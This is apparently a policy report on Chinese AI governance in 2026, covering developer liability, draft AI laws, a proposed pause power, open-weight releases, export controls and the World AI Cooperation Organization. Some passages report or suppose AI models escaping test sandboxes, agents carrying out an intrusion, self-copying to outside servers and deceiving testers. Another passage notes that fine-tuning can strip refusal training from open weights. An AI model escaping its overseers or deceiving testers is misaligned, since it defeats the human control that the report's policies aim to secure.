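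Suppose a man uses a chatbot's advice to make a poison and injures twenty people. The victims sue the developer. If other companies test their models for such advice and filter it out, and this developer did neither, the victims have a good argument that it was at fault. If the court agrees, its opinion could expose any company that skips these precautions to liability, even if only a few companies take them now. A developer that had tested carefully would have a better defence, so it has a reason to keep records of its tests.

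The opinion gives weaker protection against the worst cases. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a lawsuit begins only after the harm. If a model copies itself to outside servers without hurting an identifiable person, there may be no one who can sue. Some of the reasoning behind the fault rule is also poorly suited to frontier AI. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, an article in Legal Daily, explains that self-driving cars and other physical products fall under product liability, while generative AI mostly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. This reasoning makes sense for a false statement about someone's criminal record, but less so for instructions for growing a dangerous virus, which are also digital information.

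The court tried to protect the public without holding back the industry. Members of its adjudication committee wanted to curb developers' "impulse" to pursue profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026). But the court chose ordinary fault liability, partly because it feared heavier liability would discourage innovation while the industry was young. The same newspaper's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that the court also told judges they may excuse suppliers of free open-source code who have disclosed its functions and safety risks. Such disclosure helps careful users but does not prevent deliberate misuse of the code.

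### Why there is no comprehensive AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In October it added a single article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which let it mention AI without settling the harder questions.

Opponents of a comprehensive law mainly argue that the technology changes too fast. Two articles in state media in April 2026 said that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid. The Party also does not need an AI law to control what chatbots say about politics, because CAC can already keep an unfiled chatbot off the market. Ng found that officials prefer to apply existing rules flexibly and try out policies locally, and after issuing its generative AI rules, CAC worked largely through TC260's standards and frameworks. Geopolitechs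 saw an intense academic debate with little apparent effect on a more cautious government.

A comprehensive law would also have to settle which agency leads AI regulation. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of one of the scholars' proposals, complains that the present system is fragmented, poorly coordinated and unclear about authority. CAC, the industry ministry and the NDRC each have a claim to lead, and none has an obvious reason to give up its role. Zhou wants early legislation and rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, but he admits that China's legal scholars have not agreed that a comprehensive law is needed now.

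The official position on AI legislation shifted during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on legislation for AI and other fields. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation itself, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards that apply throughout an AI system's life. ifeng reports that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and sandboxes would reduce the burden on companies.

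These reports give no date for a bill, and ifeng's description of the plan as one of the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks is premature. Three days after the announcement, the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The disclosure requirement deserves the most attention because regulators cannot act on a model that deceives its testers if only its developer knows about the deception.

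### What the scholars' drafts would do

Scholars have offered the government several models for regulating AI. Zhou Hui's group proposed requiring companies to get a permit before developing or providing any AI on a "negative list" of risky products. A rival draft, led by Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law, would place extra safety duties on developers of "critical AI". This category covers AI in critical infrastructure and foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size or use.

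Zhang's approach identifies frontier models more directly, because a regulator can measure computing power before anyone uses the model. But a small, efficient model may still be dangerous. Zhou's list could include such a model by name or capability, if officials knew about the danger in time.

Nanjing University scholars published a third draft in April 2026. It is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the other two, and leaves most details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier argued for a short basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft would ban some uses of AI, including for terrorism, serious harm to national security and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It classes other activities as high-risk because of their setting, such as courts, banks and hospitals, or because the system can spread information widely,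 make automated decisions or mobilise society.

This list covers frontier models only loosely. "Automated decision-making" could include an agent that breaks into networks, but it also describes software that approves loans. Building a bioweapon would presumably be a banned use, but banning it does not give developers a way to test whether their models could help someone do it. Scholars at Zhejiang University made another proposal in October 2026.

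#### The power to pause

Zhou Hui has suggested the strongest measure. In a late 2025 essay, he argued that the State Council should have legal authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular AI technologies that pose extreme risks, including superintelligent systems that might threaten human survival. He called this a legal "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. The proposal is a personal recommendation, not government policy, and AI Safety in China lists it among the further measures he wants after a comprehensive law has passed.

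The idea also has some support close to CAC. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and stopping the deployment of dangerous models. The conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety, which suggests its political leaders had not taken up the proposal.

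Beijing arguably needs little new authority to stop a Chinese company. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's huge share sale two days before trading was due to begin. They knew about that sale in advance, but they might not know that a laboratory had trained a model able to escape its test environment. A useful pause law would therefore need a duty to report such findings as well as a power to act on them. It would also have to specify which test results justify a pause, because officials who fear falling behind the United States will be reluctant to stop a leading Chinese laboratory on a vague suspicion.

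Despite their rival drafts, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan jointly argued in a 2025 article in the journal Science for simplifying Chinese AI rules, possibly through a single law. Their co-authors included industry experts such as Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. The group said that exempting research and open-source releases had helped innovation, but recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of extreme risks from misuse. They also asked Chinese developers for better evidence that their safety measures work. A law along these lines would preserve most of the industry's freedom and add duties for a handful of companies.

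### Is China stricter than the West?

Foreign commentators often describe China as the strictest regulator of AI, which is largely true for AI services offered to the public. Before launching a chatbot in China, a company must show a government office that the chatbot gives politically acceptable answers. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires this. China has also regulated recommendation algorithms, labels for AI-generated content and emotional companions in unusual detail. *China's new AI rules*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the earlier regulations as mainly about content, algorithms and data, and the companion rules as a response to harms that content moderation cannot address.

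The claim is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. China's 2023 measures contain no equivalent test for a frontier model. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law either, and relies on older laws, state rules and lawsuits, so the comparison depends partly on which Western government China is compared with.

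China's system might make some models safer as a side effect. A company that has built teams and software to stop its chatbot discussing banned politics can use the same teams and software to stop it discussing nerve agents. CAC can also demand changes quickly, and companies have good reason to obey. But these advantages begin only when a company offers its service to the Chinese public. TC260's 2026 framework describes incidents in which models broke out of isolated test environments, and the 2023 measures do not cover that stage. A laboratory could train a model with strong hacking abilities and use it on its own code for months before those measures required it to file anything.

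## Open-weight models and export controls

The Chinese state encourages companies to release their best models as open weights, and the AI technology export controls it proposed in October 2026 barely affect open release. Yet officials warn that AI could escape human control or help criminals, and nobody can take back a dangerous model once its weights are public.

### Why the state favours open weights

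On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Wire China (2026), within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, the first Chinese model to do so. The next day Xi told attendees at WAIC to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

Trivium China attributes Xi's enthusiasm mainly to Beijing's chance to get developers everywhere building on Chinese technology, since there are few cheap, open American alternatives. Kendra Schaefer said on Trivium China's podcast that people in China had hoped for something like this for 15 years, but that before language models their best prospects were consumer platforms and online shopping.

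Openness also makes Chinese companies less dependent on American suppliers. Graham Webster pointed out in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that a company short of advanced chips struggles to serve users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, users can supply their own computing power. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open models also help China's chip industry grow and spread Chinese technical standards to the Global South. A government there can run an open model on its own servers and adapt it to local languages, and no foreign company can cut off its access.

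The companies have commercial reasons too. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in Shanghai that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots earn little in China, so a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. That could discourage openness if foreign customers would pay for a closed model. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* describes China's commitment to openness as real but dependent on conditions that may not last.

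### What a developer gives up

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it handles every request. It can refuse a question about nerve agents, notice a customer who asks fifty related questions, close the account and quickly correct the model. Publishing the weights removes these protections.

Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. It can delete the original files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep and share their copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this the starting point for any policy, because controls have to work somewhere other than at the developer.

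Users can also remove the safeguards. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone with the weights can undo the refusals by training the model on examples of obedient answers, which takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks.

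Finally, the developer cannot see how people use the copies. If a gang uses one to plan an attack, the developer has no record of the conversation and no account to close.

A model's size gives some protection against misuse. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a lone criminal would have to rent powerful servers, and the firm renting them out might notice. This protection will weaken as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

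Moonshot tried to deal with the problem before release by reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor it introduced in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Removing an ability should last longer than teaching a model to refuse requests. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a determined user could probably restore some of the lost ability with further training.

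### Closed American models as a threat to China

Chinese officials don't accept that closed models are the safe alternative. In a September 2026 article, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned about Anthropic's Mythos and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a danger to China's critical infrastructure.

His worry is understandable, because whoever controls a model that excels at finding software flaws can look for them in Chinese power grids and banks, while Chinese engineers may be unable to use the same model to find and fix them first. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners' access to Mythos 5, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. The department had lifted the restriction by early July, but the episode showed that Washington could cut off Chinese defenders' access at short notice.

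Chinese developers offer open models as the answer, because security teams can inspect, modify and privately run them. One good example comes from Hugging Face, the American model-sharing site. The Straits Times reported that it used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Investigators have to handle real attack code, which a cautious model may refuse to discuss.

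The argument also applies to China's own models. RANE describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. If Mythos endangers Chinese infrastructure, so does a nearly equal model that anyone can download, including criminals and American agencies. Defenders gain more than attackers only if they repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A large bank may manage that, but a county hospital running ten-year-old software probably won't.

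In July 2026, Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. RANE adds that the restrictions might have covered open-weight models as well as closed ones. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, interpreted the talks as a sign that Beijing was torn between spreading its models and containing their cyber abilities. Xi's speech ten days later showed the same tension. Trivium noted that he praised open source but also called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems.

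The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may settle on a compromise in the form of "tiered governance" (分级管理), with stricter treatment for riskier open models.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes changes to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The changes would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

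The ministries would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists two more bans. One covers models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The other covers high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

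Companies would need a licence to export AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, and some technology for designing AI chips and linking them into large clusters. They would also need one for the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models

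Rong's thresholds for agents include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 outside tools, each with a minimum accuracy or success rate.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but Rong places it in the top ten.

A company's obligations depend on how it takes the model abroad, as China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained in an interview with its spokesperson, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*.

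| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it applies |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an ordinary licence |

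The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. They therefore exclude the existing open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they do cover ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model.

The policy's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register with the commerce ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. The company itself judges whether its technology is on the list.

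DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly by 22 October, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster. Concordia AI also concluded that month that the controls do not end open-weight release. This fits one of the possible explanations Graylin considered in July for the laboratories' calm, that Beijing had something narrower in mind than closing models. Yuyuan Tantian says leading companies helped assess the draft and got many of their suggestions into it, so their lobbying may also explain why it is milder than the July talks suggested.

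### Safety or sovereignty?

The ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls. The spokesperson said that terrorists or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the controls would help keep AI "always" under human control. The spokesperson also said the controls target no particular country.

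Rong gives more weight to keeping Chinese technology in Chinese hands, and describes the draft as the start of a stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. Rong's example is Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, it agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Under the new rules, such a company would have to register before the sale. The experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention stopping the outflow of core technologies, alongside national security. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, links the controls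 to competition with Washington, but also says that Mythos had worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

The details mostly support Rong's view. Chip design has little to do with an AI escaping its operators' control, and the events that trigger registration are the kind that would have applied to Manus. The ban on malicious-code technology is a real safety measure, but it is one of 23 items.

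Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with American policy, which it accuses of dividing the world into camps. But the commerce ministry also promises easier exports between members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which weakens the contrast.

### Does the policy match the warnings?

Given the risks of loss of control and misuse, the draft is oddly stricter about installing a model privately than about releasing its weights openly. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that crosses all three thresholds and is very good at finding software flaws. The company would need an ordinary licence to install the model privately for one bank in Singapore, and officials could ask who the customer was and why it wanted the model. But the company could get an automatic licence to release the weights to everybody, including criminals. This makes sense if the aim is to stop rivals from buying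 Chinese technology privately while Chinese models spread freely, but much less if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from the wrong people.

The thresholds don't measure danger either. Computing power and parameter counts are rough guides to what a model can do. A top-ten ranking is a worse guide because it depends on how other models perform. Next year's eleventh-best model would miss the threshold, though it may be more dangerous than this year's best.

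The biggest uncertainty is whether the ban on exporting malicious-code technology covers general-purpose models that can write working attack code. The ministry's spokesperson did not say. Automatic licences apply to restricted technology, but companies may not export banned technology at all, so a ban covering these models would give the state a red line for open release. If the ban covers only purpose-built tools, general-purpose models would be unaffected.

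In the same draft, the ministries also propose banning exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, because it directly affects human health and biosecurity. But none of the model thresholds Rong lists measures how much a model could help someone grow such microbes.

Even so, automatic licensing would give the government some information before a release. Officials could later make the licence depend on passing tests for hacking, biological misuse and deception, which would be a practical form of tiered governance. In October 2026, however, the ministry was promising to grant approval practically on request.

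### The best defence, and what would break it

Yuyuan Tantian makes the most developed safety argument for openness. Training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. If the weights are public, universities, small companies and governments can look for dangerous behaviour, repeat one another's experiments and build cheap safety tools. With a closed model, they depend on what the developer lets them see. Findings like the British institute's, that Kimi K3 could get past a test sandbox, should become more common when outsiders can run the model.

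Capable open models are already in circulation, so withholding another of roughly equal ability would do little to hinder attackers and would deprive defenders of some benefit. If China stopped publishing weights, many of those defenders would depend on American companies that the US government can order to cut off their access. For Chinese officials, that is a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep publishing weights.

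The defence works as long as each new open model adds only a little to what attackers can already do, and people can repair the damage. It would fail for a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Outside testers might find this capability within days, but they could not recall the weights, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. A model that could carry out entire cyberattacks by itself would cause a similar problem if it worked faster than hospitals and utilities could install patches.

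Loss of control would also make open release harder to defend. A closed model that escaped its operators would have to steal its own weights to run elsewhere, which a company can guard against, whereas an open model could download them.

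## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its stated priorities are training, technology and industrial cooperation, mainly for developing countries. Safety is among its aims, but official summaries of the agreement mention no department, committee or power for dealing with frontier AI risk. By November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members and was still being set up. At least two members, China and Russia, had completed domestic approval of the treaty by then.

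### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC on 26 July 2025, a few days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race with little regulation. Geopolitechs (2025) highlighted the proposed organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan from the opening ceremony. Li did not name the United States. According to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*, an archived news report, he warned against letting AI become an "exclusive game" for a few states and firms. He also complained about the shortage of chips and restrictions on exchanges of talent.

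Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026, when the government presented a white paper on global governance, China was "stepping up preparations" for the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signing followed a month later. A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty creating a permanent organisation. One likely reason for the speed is that this treaty seems to require very little of its members.

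### What the Action Plan added

Most of the Action Plan's thirteen points are about development. In the text Xinhua published as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), China calls for more research cooperation, wider use of AI in industry and public services, better digital infrastructure, open-source communities and more good data. It also proposes common standards for the energy and water that AI computing uses, a subject the 2023 Initiative and the 2024 Declaration barely addressed.

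The point on safety repeats the earlier requests for risk assessment and for tiered and category-based management, and adds more practical ones. China wants countries to share information about AI threats, develop ways of responding to emergencies, and prevent abuse by tracing how people use AI services. It also wants more spending on research into safety and interpretability, which means understanding how a model reaches its answers.

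The table compares the plan with the two earlier texts and with Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026.

| | Initiative, 2023 | Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always" under human control | Only when people use AI to prevent AI risks | "Controllability" as a general principle | AI "always" under human control |
| Testing by risk level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
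| Sharing information about threats | No | No | Yes | Early warning, but nothing on sharing it |
| Emergency response | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control by name | No | No | No | Yes |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | No | No | No | No |

Sharing information and responding to emergencies are the most useful additions, because governments can start on both without first agreeing on a theory of AI risk. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in one country breaks into a hospital network in another. The hospital's government needs to know whom to call, and the two sides need a common way to describe what the agent did. The plan has no contact point or common format for reports, and it gives no one the job of arranging them. An organisation founded a year later to promote cooperation on AI would have been a natural candidate for that job.

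### What the agreement provides

WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). A summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three objectives: wider international cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make countries' systems work together and support open-source development.

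Three days after the signing, Xinhua set out the priorities in more detail. The first is capacity building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is for WAICO to act as a platform for matching supply with demand (供需对接平台), encourage cooperation between industries and promote "AI+" projects, named after China's domestic plan, in ways that suit each member. The third is to defend the UN Charter and support the UN's work on AI, and safety is not among the three.

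The agreement has provisions on WAICO's structure, decision-making and membership, but the official summaries omit the details, including how members vote, who pays, and how many countries must complete their approval before the treaty takes effect. These rules will largely determine who controls the organisation. If members decide by consensus, China can block any proposal, but so can any other member, including Brazil or Laos. If they decide by majority, Beijing has to win votes, and the training places and technology it offers may help. Under either rule, China will have a strong say over staff and priorities if it pays most of the budget. Xinhua mentions "sovereign equality" and decisions through consultation, which sounds closer to consensus than to majority voting.

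Xinhua describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and says that joining will not affect governments' cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but the sentence is meant to reassure prospective members. The published descriptions give WAICO no power to inspect laboratories, require tests or investigate accidents, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear plants.

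WAICO could still contribute to safety through its work on standards. For example, members could agree on how to test an AI agent before it manages a power grid, or on what a company should report when an agent gets out of control. TC260 would have drafts ready for both. But a common standard for frontier models would matter mostly to the few members whose companies train them, and China is the only member known to have several such companies. WAICO's value in reducing frontier AI risk therefore depends on whether China would let other members examine its laboratories' models. China has not offered this in its published plans for the organisation.

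### Who joined

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th. The Asian signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

Going by the breakdown, the founders do not include the United States, Canada, Britain or any member of the European Union. Japan, South Korea and India are not among the Asian members named in the Chinese and post-Soviet accounts, although neither account gives a full list. Many of the founders have close ties with Beijing or poor relations with Washington. Brazil and Indonesia are harder to dismiss on those grounds, since both are large democracies with their own diplomatic ambitions.

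Eight more countries signed in Beijing two weeks later, on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. One more had signed by November, bringing the total to 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference in July, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of the delegations left without signing. Many more governments supported China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity building, which had 143 co-sponsors. Joining an organisation may require money, staff and a vote in parliament, which co-sponsoring a resolution does not, so some of the others may need more time. Still, the gap suggests that many governments that welcome Chinese help with AI are not yet ready to join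 a Chinese-led institution to get it.

#### Ratification

Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government supports it. To be bound, the government must also confirm its consent, a step it may call ratification, approval or acceptance. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was the first member to approve it and promised to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

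Russia followed when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed an order accepting the agreement, the state news service Vesti reported on 18 November. The order requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China, not the UN, keeps the official record of who has joined.

The ministry's statement in November still referred to WAICO's "preparatory process" (筹建进程). It did not name a head, give a budget or announce a first meeting of members. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, praised China for the "fastest action" in approving the treaty in under four months, but WAICO itself had no results to report.

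### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened WAIC in person for the first time, the day after the signing ceremony. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) made four recommendations, on open innovation, security, cultural diversity and global governance. Under security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said oversight must be precise and effective, and that "we" must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

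The last phrase attracted the most attention abroad. In *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin think tank MERICS calls it Xi's first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically. He had used similar language at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, which is narrower than the older, more ambiguous term "controllable".

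Arcesati doubts, however, that Chinese leaders have the same worries as foreign AI safety researchers. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech described human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. On that view, a society that let chatbots do its thinking would have lost some control even if every chatbot did what its users asked. Xi's audience could understand "loss of control" in this sense, in the sense that worries Andrew Yao and his colleagues, or both.

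Xi also told the audience to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Two of the three classes of risk in TC260's framework have these names, and the third, which includes misuse, corresponds to his separate remark about "abuses and malicious use". The match suggests that the speechwriters consulted the framework, though it does not show which of the listed risks Xi had in mind.

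In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group highlights that Xi gave safety its own section of the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it until the end or include it in a list of other topics. Lu connects the change with the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of frontier models as remote and regulate applications instead. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI has to discuss the risks that worry other countries. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

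Much of the security passage repeated Xi's request for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo's AI session in April 2025. His asking again fifteen months later suggests that officials had not yet met the request to his satisfaction. He did not assign the work to a ministry or set a date. However, he had not previously named loss of control in public, and he did so before foreign guests, in words that officials can now quote. In the four months after the speech, a minister, a spokesperson and TC260 all used some of its language on early warning or human control in their own documents. Regulators can now propose strict tests more easily because the subject is harder to dismiss as foreign or fanciful.

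Soon after the speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted in DigiChina that China would require more testing of models' capabilities before release and set stricter rules on what Chinese companies could publish. The export controls the government proposed in October would do neither, since they would give open models automatic licences without a safety test. Schaefer may still prove right if the promised AI law includes such tests.

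#### The pledges

Xi announced three kinds of help for developing countries. China will offer 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years. It will build centres for AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. And it will help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI.

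The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, a real increase over the diplomats' earlier workshops but a smaller one over the courses the science ministry had already planned. A place may mean anything from a long course to a seminar of a few days, and Xi did not say what the courses would teach. If one in ten places went to people who will run national AI testing or emergency response, 500 officials would have some practical knowledge of AI safety by 2031, which is more than most founding members are likely to have now.

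### WAICO and the United Nations

China's earlier texts gave the UN the leading role. The 2023 Initiative called for governments to discuss an AI institution within the UN framework, and the 2024 Declaration described the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. WAICO is outside that framework, with its own treaty, members and headquarters. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not a UN agency and does not have to report to the General Assembly. Xi's wording in Shanghai was also weaker than before, asking countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations".

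The UN has meanwhile set up two bodies of its own, both of which China supported in the Action Plan. The General Assembly settled their terms in a resolution of August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others compare approaches, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body covers military AI, and neither can make rules.

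China has only a modest formal role in these two bodies. No country may have more than two nationals on the panel, and China is one of 193 governments in the Dialogue. In WAICO it is the founder, the host and apparently the keeper of the treaty, which probably explains much of Beijing's interest in having its own organisation. The UN is also short of money and its members agree slowly, so a government that wants to open training centres next year may reasonably prefer to work through a smaller group.

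The two tracks do not have to conflict. For instance, the UN panel could assess the evidence on loss of control, and WAICO could train officials to understand it. They would conflict if members negotiated technical standards in WAICO instead of in bodies with wider membership. China's Action Plan gave three such bodies a central role in AI standards: the UN's telecommunications agency and the two main international standards organisations. A year later, harmonising technical standards was one of WAICO's main functions.

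UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and welcomed the new organisation. He told the conference the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

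Chinese officials can present this as a UN endorsement, but Guterres was speaking as a guest and only described where the idea came from. Even that description was generous, since the Initiative had pointed towards an institution inside the UN. His remark about seats at the table also applies to WAICO, where four fifths of the world's countries have no seat. Most could presumably join by asking, which is not true of the G7.

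### A market, a bloc or an open door?

Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's collection, makes the clearest case against WAICO, describing it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto China's "AI stack" (its chips, cloud services and models). Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, similarly treats "open source" and "inclusive AI" as the language Beijing uses to claim a role in setting global standards.

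An organisation without enforcement powers could still shape a market through technical standards. If WAICO's members adopted a common standard for how AI agents identify themselves to one another, and based it on a Chinese draft, Chinese products would comply from the first day, while American or Indian companies would have to redesign theirs. A ministry that bought agents from Huawei would then find it easier to add more Chinese products than to mix in others. None of this would require pressure from Beijing, and each purchase might be sensible in itself.

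WAICO's documents support the commercial part of this criticism. If an organisation matches supply with demand in AI and one member is by far the largest supplier, it will in practice help that member find customers. China's commerce ministry has also promised easier exports of controlled AI technology between members. Customers may still get a good deal, since Chinese models are cheap and often open. A government that downloads an open model can change suppliers more easily than one that rents a closed service.

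The evidence that WAICO is a political bloc is weaker. Members can still work with anyone else, and the official summaries mention no duty to support Chinese positions. Iran and Brazil have little in common in foreign policy. But Chinese officials use the organisation to make a political point. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presents Xi's appearance in Shanghai as a challenge to American dominance in AI. A summary of one Chinese commentary, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasts WAICO's open, inclusive path with an American one built on export controls. Beijing may count governments that joined for the training as supporters of that argument.

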